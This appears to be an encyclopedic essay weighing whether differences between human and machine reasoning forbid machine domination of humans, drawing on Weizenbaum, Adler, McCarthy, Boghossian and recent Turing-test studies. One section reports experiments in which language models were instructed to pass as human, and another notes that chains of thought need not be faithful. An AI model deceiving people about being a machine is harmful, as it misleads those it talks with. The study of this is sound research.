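# Whether Human and Machine Reasoning Are So Different That a Machine Must Not Dominate a Human

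## The argument and who has held its parts

One argument in moral philosophy and AI ethics is that, because humans and machines reason in fundamentally different ways, a machine must not dominate a human. It combines an old question in the philosophy of mind, whether a machine can think as people do, with one in political philosophy, what a person loses by living under a master. The argument bears on any machine that advises or decides in medicine, law or government, and especially on superintelligence, an AI that would greatly exceed human ability in nearly every field.

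No single author seems to have put forward the whole argument. The four steps below reconstruct it from writers who each hold a part.

1. Human reasoning and machine reasoning differ in kind, and not only in degree.
2. If something whose reasoning differs in kind from a person's dominates that person, the person loses their personhood.
3. It is always wrong to make a person lose their personhood.
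4. So a machine must not dominate a human.

Step 1 is the Difference premise. Two things differ in degree when one has more of a property they share, as a fast calculator has more speed than a slow one. They differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks. Step 2 is the Personhood premise. Personhood is the status of a being that can act for its own reasons and to whom others owe respect because of that ability. In the republican tradition of political philosophy, to dominate someone is to hold a power to interfere in their choices without being subject to their control, even if one never uses the power.

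The fourth step follows from the first three. But the argument depends heavily on step 2, and it needs a further principle (a bridge principle) to explain why control by something that reasons differently should injure a person in a way that control by another human does not.

Mortimer Adler, the American philosopher who sorted differences in kind into superficial and radical ones, and Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), come closest to step 1. Weizenbaum also comes closest to step 2. He held, and repeated in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), that an individual is "dehumanized whenever he is treated as less than a whole person". Step 3 is close to Immanuel Kant's rule that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. On step 4, Weizenbaum wanted people to keep certain tasks away from computers, and the political theorist Philip Pettit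 holds that even a kindly master wrongs those under his power.

### Weizenbaum and ELIZA

Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) is the best-known precursor of the argument. It grew out of ELIZA, a program he had published ten years earlier that let a user exchange typed sentences with a computer. ELIZA's most famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a therapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients to keep talking by turning their remarks into questions.

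ELIZA scanned each typed line for a keyword, cut the sentence up around it, swapped the pronouns and put the pieces into a template. The Eliza Archaeology project, a group of scholars who study the program's records, reprints the well-known sample conversation in *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024). When a young woman typed that her boyfriend had made her come, ELIZA printed her clause back with "your" in place of "my". When she mentioned her mother, it printed a stock request to hear more about her family. Later she typed only "Bullies", which matched no keyword, so the program returned to the remark about her boyfriend that it had stored many lines before. The program had no representation of a boyfriend, a mother or a bully, though this last reply reads like a shrewd connection.

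*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) quotes the AI historian Pamela McCorduck, who called ELIZA "a short, tricky program, based on sleight of hand". Weizenbaum would have agreed, but he had not foreseen how people would respond to it. His secretary had watched him build the program for months and knew what it was, yet after typing a few sentences to it she asked him to leave the room. He later wrote that brief exposure to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, was more hopeful and thought automation might improve therapy for patients in state psychiatric hospitals, as the Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program* recounts. According to The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.*, Weizenbaum feared that people who credited computers with feelings and thoughts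 would come to put the machines' decisions above human intuition and needs.

The story of the secretary is thin evidence. The Eliza Archaeology project accepts that she used the program but has not identified her. It also found that the specimen conversation differs between the archive and the printed versions, so somebody tidied it for publication. The story supports the claim that people readily project understanding onto text, but it has no bearing on whether a machine could understand, and Weizenbaum needed a separate argument for that.

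### An alien intelligence

He wrote that he could see no upper limit, in principle, to how intelligent a computer might become, a point readers often miss. But he held that intelligence gets its content from socialization, by which he meant acquiring knowledge through experience with the world. Because a computer's experience must differ from a human being's, he concluded that its intelligence, however great, must be alien to human intelligence "with respect to a certain range of human affairs".

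That last qualification matters, though Weizenbaum left it out elsewhere in the book, where he wrote that computers' intelligence "must always be an intelligence alien to genuine human problems and concerns" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Joesph Weizenbaum Quotes*). Either way, the difference he had in mind concerns what a mind can understand from the inside, and has little to do with how it reasons from premises to a conclusion. The physicist Daniel Greenberger, who defended the book in a letter to *Physics Today*, *Book-review complaint* (1977), quoted the sentence that explains why. Weizenbaum had written that an organism "is defined, in large part, by the problems it faces", and that people face problems no machine could ever face. He still held this view two months before his death in 2008, when a panel at Davos was discussing digital companions. The New Republic reports him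 saying, "She was never a child. She has no history."

After arguing that machine intelligence is alien to human intelligence, Weizenbaum wrote that however intelligent machines become, "there are some acts that ought to be attempted only by humans". The blog post *the consequences of materialist* (2021) quotes the passage at length. His prohibition rests on a distinction between deciding and choosing, which Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short guide to his book of the same name, treats as crucial. In the guide's account, deciding is a computation that someone can eventually program, while choosing comes from judgment, which also draws on things like emotion that calculation doesn't cover.

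The same book contains a second, weaker version. Since nobody yet knows how to make computers wise, he wrote, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". Because of the word "now", this rule would lapse if somebody built a wise computer, while the ban on principle would not. The four-step argument needs the ban on principle, which only the claim of permanent alienness can support.

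Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, tried to condense Weizenbaum's book into a short argument, and the result is the closest published match to the four steps. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he summarized the argument as follows. We do wrong when our actions lead to people being treated as less than "whole persons". Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore the parts of experience that no language can describe. Therefore it is wrong for us to command computers to deal with human affairs.

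Buchanan's version differs from the four-step argument. It concerns understanding, whereas the Difference premise concerns reasoning, and it forbids delegating human affairs in general, which is much broader than forbidding domination. It also places the duty on the people who deploy the machine. Buchanan was not persuaded. He pointed out that it is sometimes desirable to treat persons as anonymous units, as in voting, and that a program becomes less dangerous if it can show its line of reasoning and a competent manager remains able and willing to override it. It is unknown whether Weizenbaum accepted the summary. Weizenbaum (1976) told Buchanan by email that September that the review was "sufficiently deep" to need a careful answer, but that he sadly would not find time to write one.

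### The exchange with McCarthy

John McCarthy, a founder of the field of AI and the head of Stanford's AI laboratory, was much harsher. On 16 April 1976, Weizenbaum answered a draft of McCarthy's review, responding in turn to the five "main points" that McCarthy had found in the book. McCarthy's rejoinder, *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976), is in a file dated two days later.

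According to McCarthy, the book's first main point was that nobody can make computers reason as powerfully as humans. Weizenbaum denied having said this. He quoted his own sentence about seeing no bound, restated the claim about socialization, and added, "Nowhere do I limit the computer's 'reasoning power.'" He said McCarthy was projecting his own preoccupation onto the book, which attacked the dogmatic coupling of reason to power. McCarthy replied that he did not understand that phrase. He understood the point about experience but disagreed, citing people who are deaf, mute and blind yet develop views of the world surprisingly similar to everybody else's.

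A deaf-blind child is a good example against the view that understanding people requires the usual senses. I doubt the example counts against Weizenbaum, though, because she still has a human body and grows up among people who feed and teach her.

 What she lacks is two channels of sense. Weizenbaum was talking about the upbringing.

The second point was that there are tasks nobody should program computers to do. Weizenbaum accepted this as a main point of his book, and he and McCarthy debated it using the example of psychotherapy. McCarthy saw no objection to a machine therapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, but harms the patient and, he thought, the surgeon. He argued that surgeons have to see a patient as an object while they operate, and that many come to see everyone that way, including themselves. He held that patients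 must never be pressured, or even encouraged, to see themselves as mere objects, and he feared that computer therapy would necessarily make them do so. McCarthy replied that if the criticisms of lobotomy are right, it does not cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities. He had no particular therapy program to defend and thought it premature to work on one, but he took Weizenbaum to be treating the alienness of computers as so well proved that all such work was "obscene" in itself.

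Weizenbaum's fear here is a prediction about patients, and the only evidence he offered for it was the analogy with surgeons. The prediction does not depend on the Difference premise, because a machine that reasoned exactly as people do might still lead its patients to think of themselves as mechanisms.

On the third point, that science has led people to a wrong view of life, Weizenbaum said that no view is simply correct or wrong, and that any system of thought impoverishes the world when people take it for the only legitimate one. On the fourth, that science is not the sole or even the main source of knowledge, he asked whether McCarthy relied on science to know that his children were his. McCarthy admitted that he had misstated his position and made the narrower claim that science is the main reliable source of *general* knowledge, including knowledge of human behavior, though he was not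 satisfied with this wording either. They mostly quarreled over the fifth point, that certain people and institutions are bad. Weizenbaum said he would call very few people bad but thought the Department of Defense bad on the whole, and McCarthy offered to stop defending it if Weizenbaum would stop attacking it.

McCarthy ended with a challenge to a public debate, and one question he proposed was whether it is impossible for a computer to understand humans. Ten years later, in *Reply to Weizenbaum*, McCarthy (1986) gave his own answer. He set no limit on how well programs might come to understand people, and thought a program might learn by experiment to know more about humans than they know about themselves, as humans do with dogs and apes. On that view a difference in kind does not prevent understanding, but the comparison with animals is less reassuring about who would be in charge.

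Other early readers accepted something like Weizenbaum's premise but stopped short of his conclusion. Benjamin Kuipers, then at MIT's AI laboratory, expected an "enormous cultural gulf" between people and any intelligent computer. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book, "Computer Power and Human Reason"*, Kuipers (1976) concluded that computers would be unsuitable as psychiatrists or judges, because people in those roles need a good deal of common culture with those they serve. He meant this as a technical judgment, not a moral one. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg was persuaded by one point in the book, that compassion and judgment rest on the lifelong experience of having been human. But Lederberg (1976) rejected the idea that a mechanistic picture of people leads to cruelty, because the most savage tyrannies he knew of, including Nazism, had firmly believed in a special life force and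 reserved more of it for their own side.

Weizenbaum later refused to take comfort in the failures of AI, which is awkward for anyone who wants to build on him. In a conversation held after 1998, he told the media scholar Bernhard Pörksen that "one should not measure human dignity by what a machine can or cannot do," because the machine then becomes the measure of the human being (Pörksen, *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*). The four-step argument bases its case against domination on a contrast with machines, though it does not quite make dignity depend on their shortcomings.

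### How a language model reaches an answer

Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA's rules by hand, but nobody writes the rules of a present-day language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Engineers build a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and a training program sets those numbers.

Training starts with prediction. Software breaks an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each place in the text the network takes in the tokens so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, *z*. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

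*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The training program then checks which token came next and computes a penalty, −ln *p*, from the probability the network had given it. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The parameters come to encode grammar, facts and habits of argument because these help with prediction. Weizenbaum would have pointed out that a child does not grow up this way. But the training text is mostly what people have written to and about one another, and no program of 1976 learned from anything like it.

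After this stage, a network continues text, so it may answer a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, the answers are scored, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from human raters, from other models that imitate those raters, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

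The model answers one token at a time. It computes the probabilities, software picks a token (usually with some randomness) and adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. The parameters normally stay fixed throughout, so within a conversation the model can use only its parameters and the text in front of it, including anything that a search engine or other tool has added.

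This is why it helps a model to write out intermediate steps, its chain of thought. Suppose a school must move 150 pupils in buses that hold 40. A model that answers at once must produce "4" straight from the question. A model with a chain of thought can first write that three buses carry 120, then that 30 pupils remain, then that they need a fourth bus, and each line becomes input for the next. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has made these chains long, often with false starts and corrections. The training rewards chains that end in the right answer, which need not be the ones a human reader would find most faithful or clear. The chain of thought also does not record the arithmetic inside the network that picks each token.

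## What it means to differ in kind and not in degree

In *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967), Mortimer Adler examined what it means to differ in kind by asking how human beings differ from other animals. He brought in machines mainly to test his answer, but his distinctions apply to them just as well, and without those distinctions it is hard to say what the Difference premise claims.

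### Apparent, superficial and radical differences

In *Intellect* (reprinted 2020), a later book on the same subject, Adler gives two runways of unequal length as an example of a difference in degree, and vertebrates and invertebrates as an example of a difference in kind. A single property that one thing has and the other lacks, such as a backbone, is enough for a difference in kind. Finding more such properties makes us surer that the difference is one of kind, but doesn't make it any greater. Two things can differ in kind even if they also share many properties in different amounts.

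Some differences only look like differences in kind. Adler's view, as Judith Economos explained in *Identity and "The Difference"* (RAND Corporation, 1968), was that an apparent difference in kind is a large difference in degree with no intermediate cases, though there could be some. If every runway in the world were either 500 or 4,000 meters long, pilots might talk of two kinds of runway, but anyone could build one of 2,000 meters. A reviewer of Adler's book in The New York Review of Books thought Adler had passed over this possibility too quickly. Dolphins, or a lost tribe of Neanderthals, might turn out to talk like bright four-year-olds, which would start to fill the gap between people and animals. With machines, there are already many intermediate cases among the programs between ELIZA and present-day language models.

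Adler divided the real differences in kind into two sorts. Ice and water differ in kind, since you can walk on one and swim in the other, but the difference is superficial, because a difference in degree lies underneath. In both, the molecules are the same and move at different speeds. In Economos's more formal version, *x* and *y* differ superficially when *x* has some property *Q*, *y* lacks it, and there is a quantity *P* with a threshold *c* such that

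*P*(*x*) > *c* > *P*(*y*)

and this fully explains why only *x* has *Q*. For water and ice, *Q* is the ability to flow, *P* is the motion of the molecules, and *c* is the amount of motion at which ice melts (if the pressure stays the same).

A difference in kind is radical when it cannot be fully explained by a quantity passing a threshold, though the quantity may still be necessary. Adler agreed that nobody thinks without a brain, and that a brain may have to reach a certain size before it can support speech. But he denied that size, or anything else about the brain, could be the whole explanation.

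The Difference premise needs more than an apparent difference. Whether it needs a radical one depends on how much the prohibition is supposed to cover. Suppose that people can grasp reasons and present machines cannot, because grasping reasons takes more connections or more training than those machines have. That difference would be superficial, and it would last only until somebody built a bigger or better-trained machine. The prohibition would then lapse, like Weizenbaum's weaker rule. The argument therefore seems to need a radical difference if it is to forbid domination by any machine, however advanced.

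One way around this is that a superintelligence might lie beyond a second threshold, as steam lies beyond water, and have some property that people lack. The difference would be superficial, but it would not go away as machines improved. Oddly, though, the machine would now have the extra property, and the argument would give no reason to oppose domination by a machine that reasoned at about the human level.

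The idea of a radical difference has problems of its own. Adler wanted to give his readers an example from the physical world but admitted that he couldn't. He expected somebody to find a difference of degree underneath any case he chose below the human level. Economos had the opposite complaint, that the definition makes every physical object radically different from every other. No two objects occupy the same place at the same time, and there is no halfway point between occupying a place and not occupying it.

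She thought Adler could probably repair the definition by limiting the properties that count. Even then, her best examples seemed to depend on how people choose to describe things. A gas has a temperature and a single molecule has none, but that is partly because nobody has defined temperature for a single molecule. Her complaint also limits which differences a defender of the Difference premise can appeal to. Brains contain proteins and computer chips do not, which is a real difference in kind, and possibly a radical one, but it does not by itself show a difference in reasoning.

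### Adler's argument from concepts

Adler thought the human power to use concepts was a radical difference between people and other animals. He started from speech, arguing that people make statements while other animals, as far as he could tell, only signal. A child who is told that a kindergarten is a place where children play and learn can use the word properly before ever seeing one. According to Adler, no chimpanzee had ever learned a symbol from a description alone.

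To explain this, Adler distinguished concepts from what he called perceptual abstractions. A rat that finds its food behind triangles will learn to go to other triangles, including ones of a new size or color. Its disposition to treat certain shapes alike works only while it has such a shape in front of it. Someone with the concept of a triangle understands what triangles are even when none is present, and can think in the same way about things that nobody could perceive. In an example Adler took from the neurologist Karl Lashley, perceptual abstraction is enough to recognize the letter A in many typefaces, but not to recognize that an English sentence and a German one mean the same thing, because the two sentences need not look or sound alike.

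Adler then tried to show that nothing physical could have concepts. In a lecture of 1966, *Man and machine, part 1*, he set out the argument, which he traced to Aristotle and Aquinas, in four steps:

1. Concepts are the means by which we grasp what is common to all the things of a kind.
2. To do this, concepts must themselves be universal.
3. Whatever exists in matter is an individual thing, such as this dog or that triangle.
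4. So concepts do not exist in matter, and the action of a brain cannot be the whole explanation of conceptual thought.

If the argument is sound, it establishes the Difference premise. A computer is entirely material, so it could not have concepts, whatever its size, and its reasoning would differ radically from a person's.

People with certain brain injuries can see an object but no longer understand what sort of thing it is. To those who raised this as an objection, Adler replied that such injuries prove only that the brain is necessary for conceptual thought, and that Aquinas had known about their effects in the thirteenth century. The reply is fair, but if no discovery about the brain could ever count against the argument, then the argument depends entirely on its second and third steps.

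Economos accepted much of this, including that people have concepts and that universals are not material objects, but she denied that a universal has to be in the brain for the brain to think of it. She compared thinking to speaking. The word "dog" is an abstract type, but each time someone says it, they make one particular sound. In the same way, in her view, when a person thinks of dogs in general, a particular process in that person's brain stands for them.

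The reviewer in The New York Review of Books made a similar point with a lock. Securing doors is a universal function, which a lock can perform any number of times, yet nobody thinks a lock needs an immaterial part.

Adler could reply that both of them take for granted what he wanted explained, which is how a particular bit of matter comes to stand for every dog, including dogs nobody has met. That is a real question, but he was in a poor position to press it. As Economos noticed, he had already allowed that a purely physical brain can support perceptual abstractions, which are also about things. The rat's disposition covers triangles the rat has never seen. If matter can support that much generality, Adler needs a reason why it can't support more, and his four steps don't give one. The second step infers what concepts *are* from what they are *about*, and nothing in the argument justifies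 that inference.

### The conversation test

Adler believed the argument but did not expect scientists to, so he also offered them a test that could prove him wrong. The test goes back to René Descartes, the seventeenth-century French philosopher, who allowed that a machine might utter words when touched in the right spot. But he held that it could never arrange words to reply sensibly to everything said to it.

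The British mathematician Alan Turing introduced the modern form of the test in 1950. He described a game in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the questioner, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the questioner would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

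*The Challenge to the Computer* (reprinted 2004), which comes from the fourteenth chapter of Adler's book, sets conditions that the machine must meet. It must be what Adler called a robot, which begins with a few fixed connections, as a baby does, and then learns from its own experience and from teachers, rather than a computer that only follows its program. It must also simulate human conversation as an airplane simulates the flight of birds, and may work quite differently inside. Adler saw no need to define thinking first. He argued that we credit people with concepts because they can talk, so we would be equally justified in crediting a machine that could.

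Adler gave the scoring rule in an August 1967 lecture at Aspen that shares its title with his book, *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (reprinted 2007). The machine passes if the questioner does no better than guessing, or is right about half the time. Adler expected a decisive answer within "the next fifty or one hundred and fifty years".

He thought that a machine passing the test would prove that human beings differ only superficially from other animals, because people would have built the machine and would know it contained only material parts. He dismissed as "ghosts or pixies" the suggestion that an immaterial factor might have slipped in during assembly. A talking dolphin would prove much less, because people did not build it. If a machine passed, he would have to look for the mistake in his argument. He thought much depended on this question, including free will and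 the case against slavery. Failure could never be as conclusive, because another attempt is always possible. Each failure would only make a radical difference more probable.

A machine that passed the test would damage the Difference premise more than it would damage Adler's argument. Adler was comparing people with animals, and he used the machine as evidence about what matter can do. The Difference premise compares people with machines. If a machine has conceptual thought, it has what Adler thought set people apart, and a defender of the premise must look for some other property that separates people from machines.

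By 1985 Adler was sure that no machine would pass. He argued in *Computers and Robots* (reprinted 2014) that nobody can program a machine for a long conversation because its turns are unpredictable. This may be a good argument against a machine that follows a script, but it overlooks the distinction he drew in 1967 between such machines and ones that learn. The builders of a machine that has learned to talk do not need to foresee the conversation.

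### Machines that play Turing's game

In March 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, announced that a machine had passed the Turing test. Their first report was *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). A journal published the full version, which added a longer test, in May 2026 as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*.

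The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each game, a questioner used a split screen to chat for up to five minutes with a person on one side and a program on the other, then chose which was the human. The programs were ELIZA and three language models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 (both from OpenAI) and LLaMa-3.1-405B (from Meta). Every language model was told to convince the questioner that it was human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received a persona prompt to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

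When the models had the persona prompt, questioners took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games and LLaMa in 56%, which is close to guessing. Without the prompt, the rates were 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for LLaMa. Questioners took ELIZA for the human in 23% of games, and GPT-4o, which never had the persona prompt, in 21%.

The median five-minute game contained eight messages, and most questioners made small talk. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. So Jones and Bergen ran the test again with 205 people and made every game last 15 minutes. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. Questioners chose GPT-5 over the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56%, and ELIZA in 17%.

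LLaMa gives the cleaner comparison because the model did not change. It had won 65% of the five-minute games with Prolific participants. The drop to 56% could be chance in samples of this size, but it could also mean that more time helps the questioner a little.

Sharon Temtsin and colleagues got nearly the opposite result in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), where they tried to follow Turing's own description and set no time limit. The questioner sat alone with two laptops and labelled one "HUMAN" and the other "COMPUTER". The questioner correctly identified the machine, GPT-4-Turbo, in 36 of 37 games. The games lasted 14 minutes on average.

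They also ran the original game with a man and a woman, which researchers rarely do. Questioners got 16 of 37 right, or 43%, which is not statistically different from guessing. Adler had assumed this result.

| Test | Time | Machine | Games in which the questioner found the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | up to 5 min | GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 27% |
| | | LLaMa-3.1, persona prompt | 44% |
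| | | GPT-4.5, no persona prompt | 64% |
| | | ELIZA | 77% |
| Jones and Bergen | 15 min | GPT-5, persona prompt | 41% |
| | | LLaMa-3.1, persona prompt | 44% |
| | | ELIZA | 83% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | no limit | GPT-4-Turbo | 97% |

Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain the earlier passes, but their own data give this little support, since game length had no significant effect on whether the questioner got it right. The choice of machine is a likelier explanation. GPT-4-Turbo is older than any of the models that passed, and it was given the odd instruction to write formal sentences while making frequent grammatical errors. Their account of what Turing wrote is better supported. His criterion was the comparison with the man and the woman. He mentioned five minutes and a 70% chance of a correct identification as a prediction about computers some fifty years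 on, a point that *Who are you?* (2026) also makes.

It is unclear whether these results meet Adler's condition. A language model is not the programmed computer that he excluded, since it learned to talk and its mistakes are not mechanical faults. But he also required that the machine learn from its own experience, and a language model may have learned only from other people's.

The persona prompt is a description in plain English, like the direction an actor takes. It might look like indirect programming, and Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that would take. Still, the model has to turn the description into replies to remarks that nobody foresaw.

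The models with the persona prompt clearly pass on score. Adler's lecture made passing oddly easy by saying that a questioner must be right 85 or 90% of the time to prove that he is not guessing. Even ELIZA would pass by that rule, in both the short and the long tests, although questioners were right in 77% of its 133 five-minute games, which is far beyond luck. So the rule can't be what he needed. His basic standard, that the questioner does no better than chance, is the sensible one, and GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and LLaMa have all met it.

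A deeper problem with the game is that it rewards disguise. Jones and Bergen found that questioners were unusually accurate when they picked the human because that player *didn't* know something. A machine that loses because it knows too much has not shown that it lacks concepts. Style can also give a machine away. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), a small experiment that mixed people with AI agents, people could identify the agents, whose messages were more than three times as long as the people's.

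Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed more than 3,800 people pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by a GPT model. When asked to find the human answer, people did only slightly better than chance if the other answer came from GPT-5. Yet a simple statistical model using features such as typos, punctuation and repetition could separate the two kinds of answer with 92.5% accuracy, and GPT-5 was a far better judge than the people were. So people's failure to tell two texts apart doesn't show that the texts are alike. But Descartes's standard was sensible replies to whatever anyone says, so differences in features like punctuation don't matter to it. A model that admits to being a machine could meet that standard, and language models come close to doing so every day in ordinary use.

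### What a defender can still say

The easiest reply is to ask for a harder test. Jones and Bergen suggest games of an hour or more, with expert questioners and perhaps rewards for getting it right. This is reasonable, since Adler in 1985 had in mind an extended conversation, and 15 minutes of chat is hardly that. But a defender who asks for a longer test should say in advance how long is long enough. Otherwise no result could refute the claim of a radical difference, and Adler offered the test because he wanted his view to be open to refutation.

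A better reply is that a language model's fluency may reflect the concepts of the people who wrote its training text rather than any of its own. Adler inferred concepts from speech, but he refused to credit animals with concepts when something simpler would explain what they do. He wasn't thinking of a machine trained on human text. Whether the reply works depends on what a network has to acquire to continue such text well, and the test can't show this because it covers only the machine's answers. Adler treated learning a word from a description as a mark of the human mind, which is a little awkward for him, since a language model learns words almost entirely from other words.

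Religious believers have a third way out, which the reviewer in The New York Review of Books pointed out in 1968. Someone who holds that God gives each child a soul at conception can say that engineers have found another set of material conditions under which God does the same. Adler scorned the idea. It does not support the Difference premise anyway, because a machine with a soul like ours would be the same in kind as us.

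Adler may have picked the wrong property. His test bears on whether matter can support conceptual speech. If a machine passed, that would refute his reason for believing in a radical difference, but it would not rule out every other reason. No score in Turing's game would refute Weizenbaum's point about upbringing, since a machine could converse perfectly without ever having been a child. But anyone who relies on that point has to explain why a childhood should change how a person reasons, and not only what the person knows and cares about.

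## Four arguments that human reasoning differs in kind

Talking like a person doesn't prove that a machine reasons like one, so a defender of the Difference premise can still look for a property of human reasoning that machines lack. Philosophers have suggested at least four: what a person does when drawing a conclusion, the ability to step back from an impulse, the understanding that comes from having a body and living among other people, and a supposed power to see mathematical truths that no machine can prove.

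### Taking one thing to support another

In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) asked what happens when someone draws a conclusion. In his main example, a person wakes up, recalls that it rained last night, knows that rain makes the streets wet, and concludes that the streets are wet.

Inference takes more than the first two beliefs causing the third, because one belief can cause another without any inference. In a case that Boghossian borrows from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, a man believes he sees Aline, which makes him drop his coffee, which stains his shirt, which leads him to believe that his shirt has a stain. He did not infer the stain from his belief about Aline. Requiring a more direct cause does not solve the problem, as Boghossian's second case shows. Whenever a habitually depressed man thinks that he is having fun, he immediately thinks that there is so much suffering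 in the world. The first thought causes the second directly, but he still hasn't inferred one from the other.

According to Boghossian, the man hasn't made an inference because he doesn't regard his fun as support for the thought about suffering. Boghossian's Taking Condition holds that people infer only if they take their premises to support their conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. He found the idea in the German logician Gottlob Frege. The condition also explains why nobody can infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic. The theorem follows from them, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to find a proof, and without one no ordinary person can see that it follows.

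The argument for a difference in kind then goes like this:

1. To infer is to take one's premises to support one's conclusion, and to conclude for that reason.
2. People do this.
3. In a machine, one state merely causes the next.
4. So people infer and machines do not.

Boghossian accepts the conclusion for a different reason. *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian 2018) surveys everything that people call inference, including mathematical proofs, children's reasoning at hide-and-seek, the behavior of birds and the workings of computers. Boghossian is interested in the kind that makes thinkers responsible for reasoning well or badly. He excludes machines because we don't hold them responsible for their reasoning, but at most their designers, builders or users. This is our current custom, and it might have to change if a machine did take its premises to support its conclusions,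 so the argument needs independent support for step 3.

Lewis Carroll's comic dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) presents an older problem with step 1. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing, but not that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to grant that if the first two statements are true, the third must be. The Tortoise agrees and has him write this down as a further premise, but still won't accept the conclusion until he adds another, that if all three premises are true, the conclusion must be. Months later, Achilles is still adding premises.

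The same regress threatens the Taking Condition. If taking the premises to support the conclusion is a further belief, that belief looks like another premise. If taking is following a rule, the thinker must work out that the rule applies to the case, which is itself an inference. If taking is only a habit of moving from such premises to such a conclusion, the regress does not arise, but nothing then distinguishes the person thinking about rain from the depressed man.

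By 2018 Boghossian thought he had an answer to the regress. On his account, a thinker starts with a vivid impression, which doesn't need to be inferred, that whenever such premises are true, the conclusion must be true too. The taking then guides the thinker without further inference, much as a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left simply does so. This is a reasonable way to stop the regress, but it makes step 3 harder to defend, because it is easy to build a machine with a standing instruction of the form "if this, do that" that controls its behavior without further inference. Boghossian can say that the player's instruction is an *intention* and the machine's is not, but he then has to explain what makes the player's instruction an intention.

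The philosopher Susanna Siegel rejects step 1. In one example from Siegel's *Inference without Reckoning*, you are waiting in line at the post office and it strikes you that the clerk is kind. You are responding to her tone of voice, her expression and how she handles the packages, but you couldn't say so. In another, you stop wanting pepperoni pizza after one slice. Without realizing it, you are responding to the salt, the grease, some moral arguments against eating meat, and the fact that someone you dislike loves pepperoni. Siegel counts both as inferences because the conclusions are better or worse depending on what you based them on, and the tastes of someone you dislike are a bad reason to dislike a pizza.

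Boghossian replies that in quick, unreflective inference the taking is there but tacit. People who have had a phone for a while no longer think about the steps for unlocking it, but they can recall them if something goes wrong. This account fits the person thinking about rain, but it fits Siegel's cases less well, because there you can't find out by reflection what you responded to. She asks what a taking you could never notice would add to the fact that you responded to those features, and it is hard to see what it would. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, similarly argues that the condition can't explain all the knowledge we ordinarily think we gain by inference.

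A defender of the Difference premise can accept much of this, since the premise requires only that people sometimes infer in Boghossian's demanding sense and that machines never do. But a lot of everyday human judgment would then belong in the same category as machine reasoning.

### Do language models infer or only associate?

In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) offer some support for step 3, at least for language models. They propose a test for telling inference from association, the distinction Boghossian's depressed man was meant to illustrate, but they don't apply the Taking Condition directly.

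The test assumes that argument cannot change an association. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, will keep feeling sick at the smell even after learning that somebody had poisoned it. Only extinction and counterconditioning can change this reaction. Extinction means encountering the smell many times without getting sick, and counterconditioning means pairing it with something pleasant. Gottlieb and colleagues infer that if only these two methods can directly change a step from one thought to another, the step is probably associative.

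They then look at the ways of changing what a language model does:

- **More training on text.** A model that has seen only the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will follow "sleep" with "furiously". If it trains on all of Wikipedia, it will stop. They count this as extinction.
- **Training on human ratings.** Raters give low scores to replies like "that's a stupid question", and the model stops producing them. They count this as counterconditioning.
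- **Changing the settings.** Turning up the temperature makes the choice of tokens more random, but it isn't aimed at any particular step of thought.
- **Talking to the model.** You can tell it that Baltimore is not in Texas, which is a good reason to stop thinking that Baltimore is the capital of Texas.

Gottlieb and colleagues deny that the last is persuasion, although it looks like it. They argue that a reason can move a thinker only if the thinker believes it, and that a model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its parameters, which don't change during a conversation. They conclude that language models, if they think at all, probably only associate.

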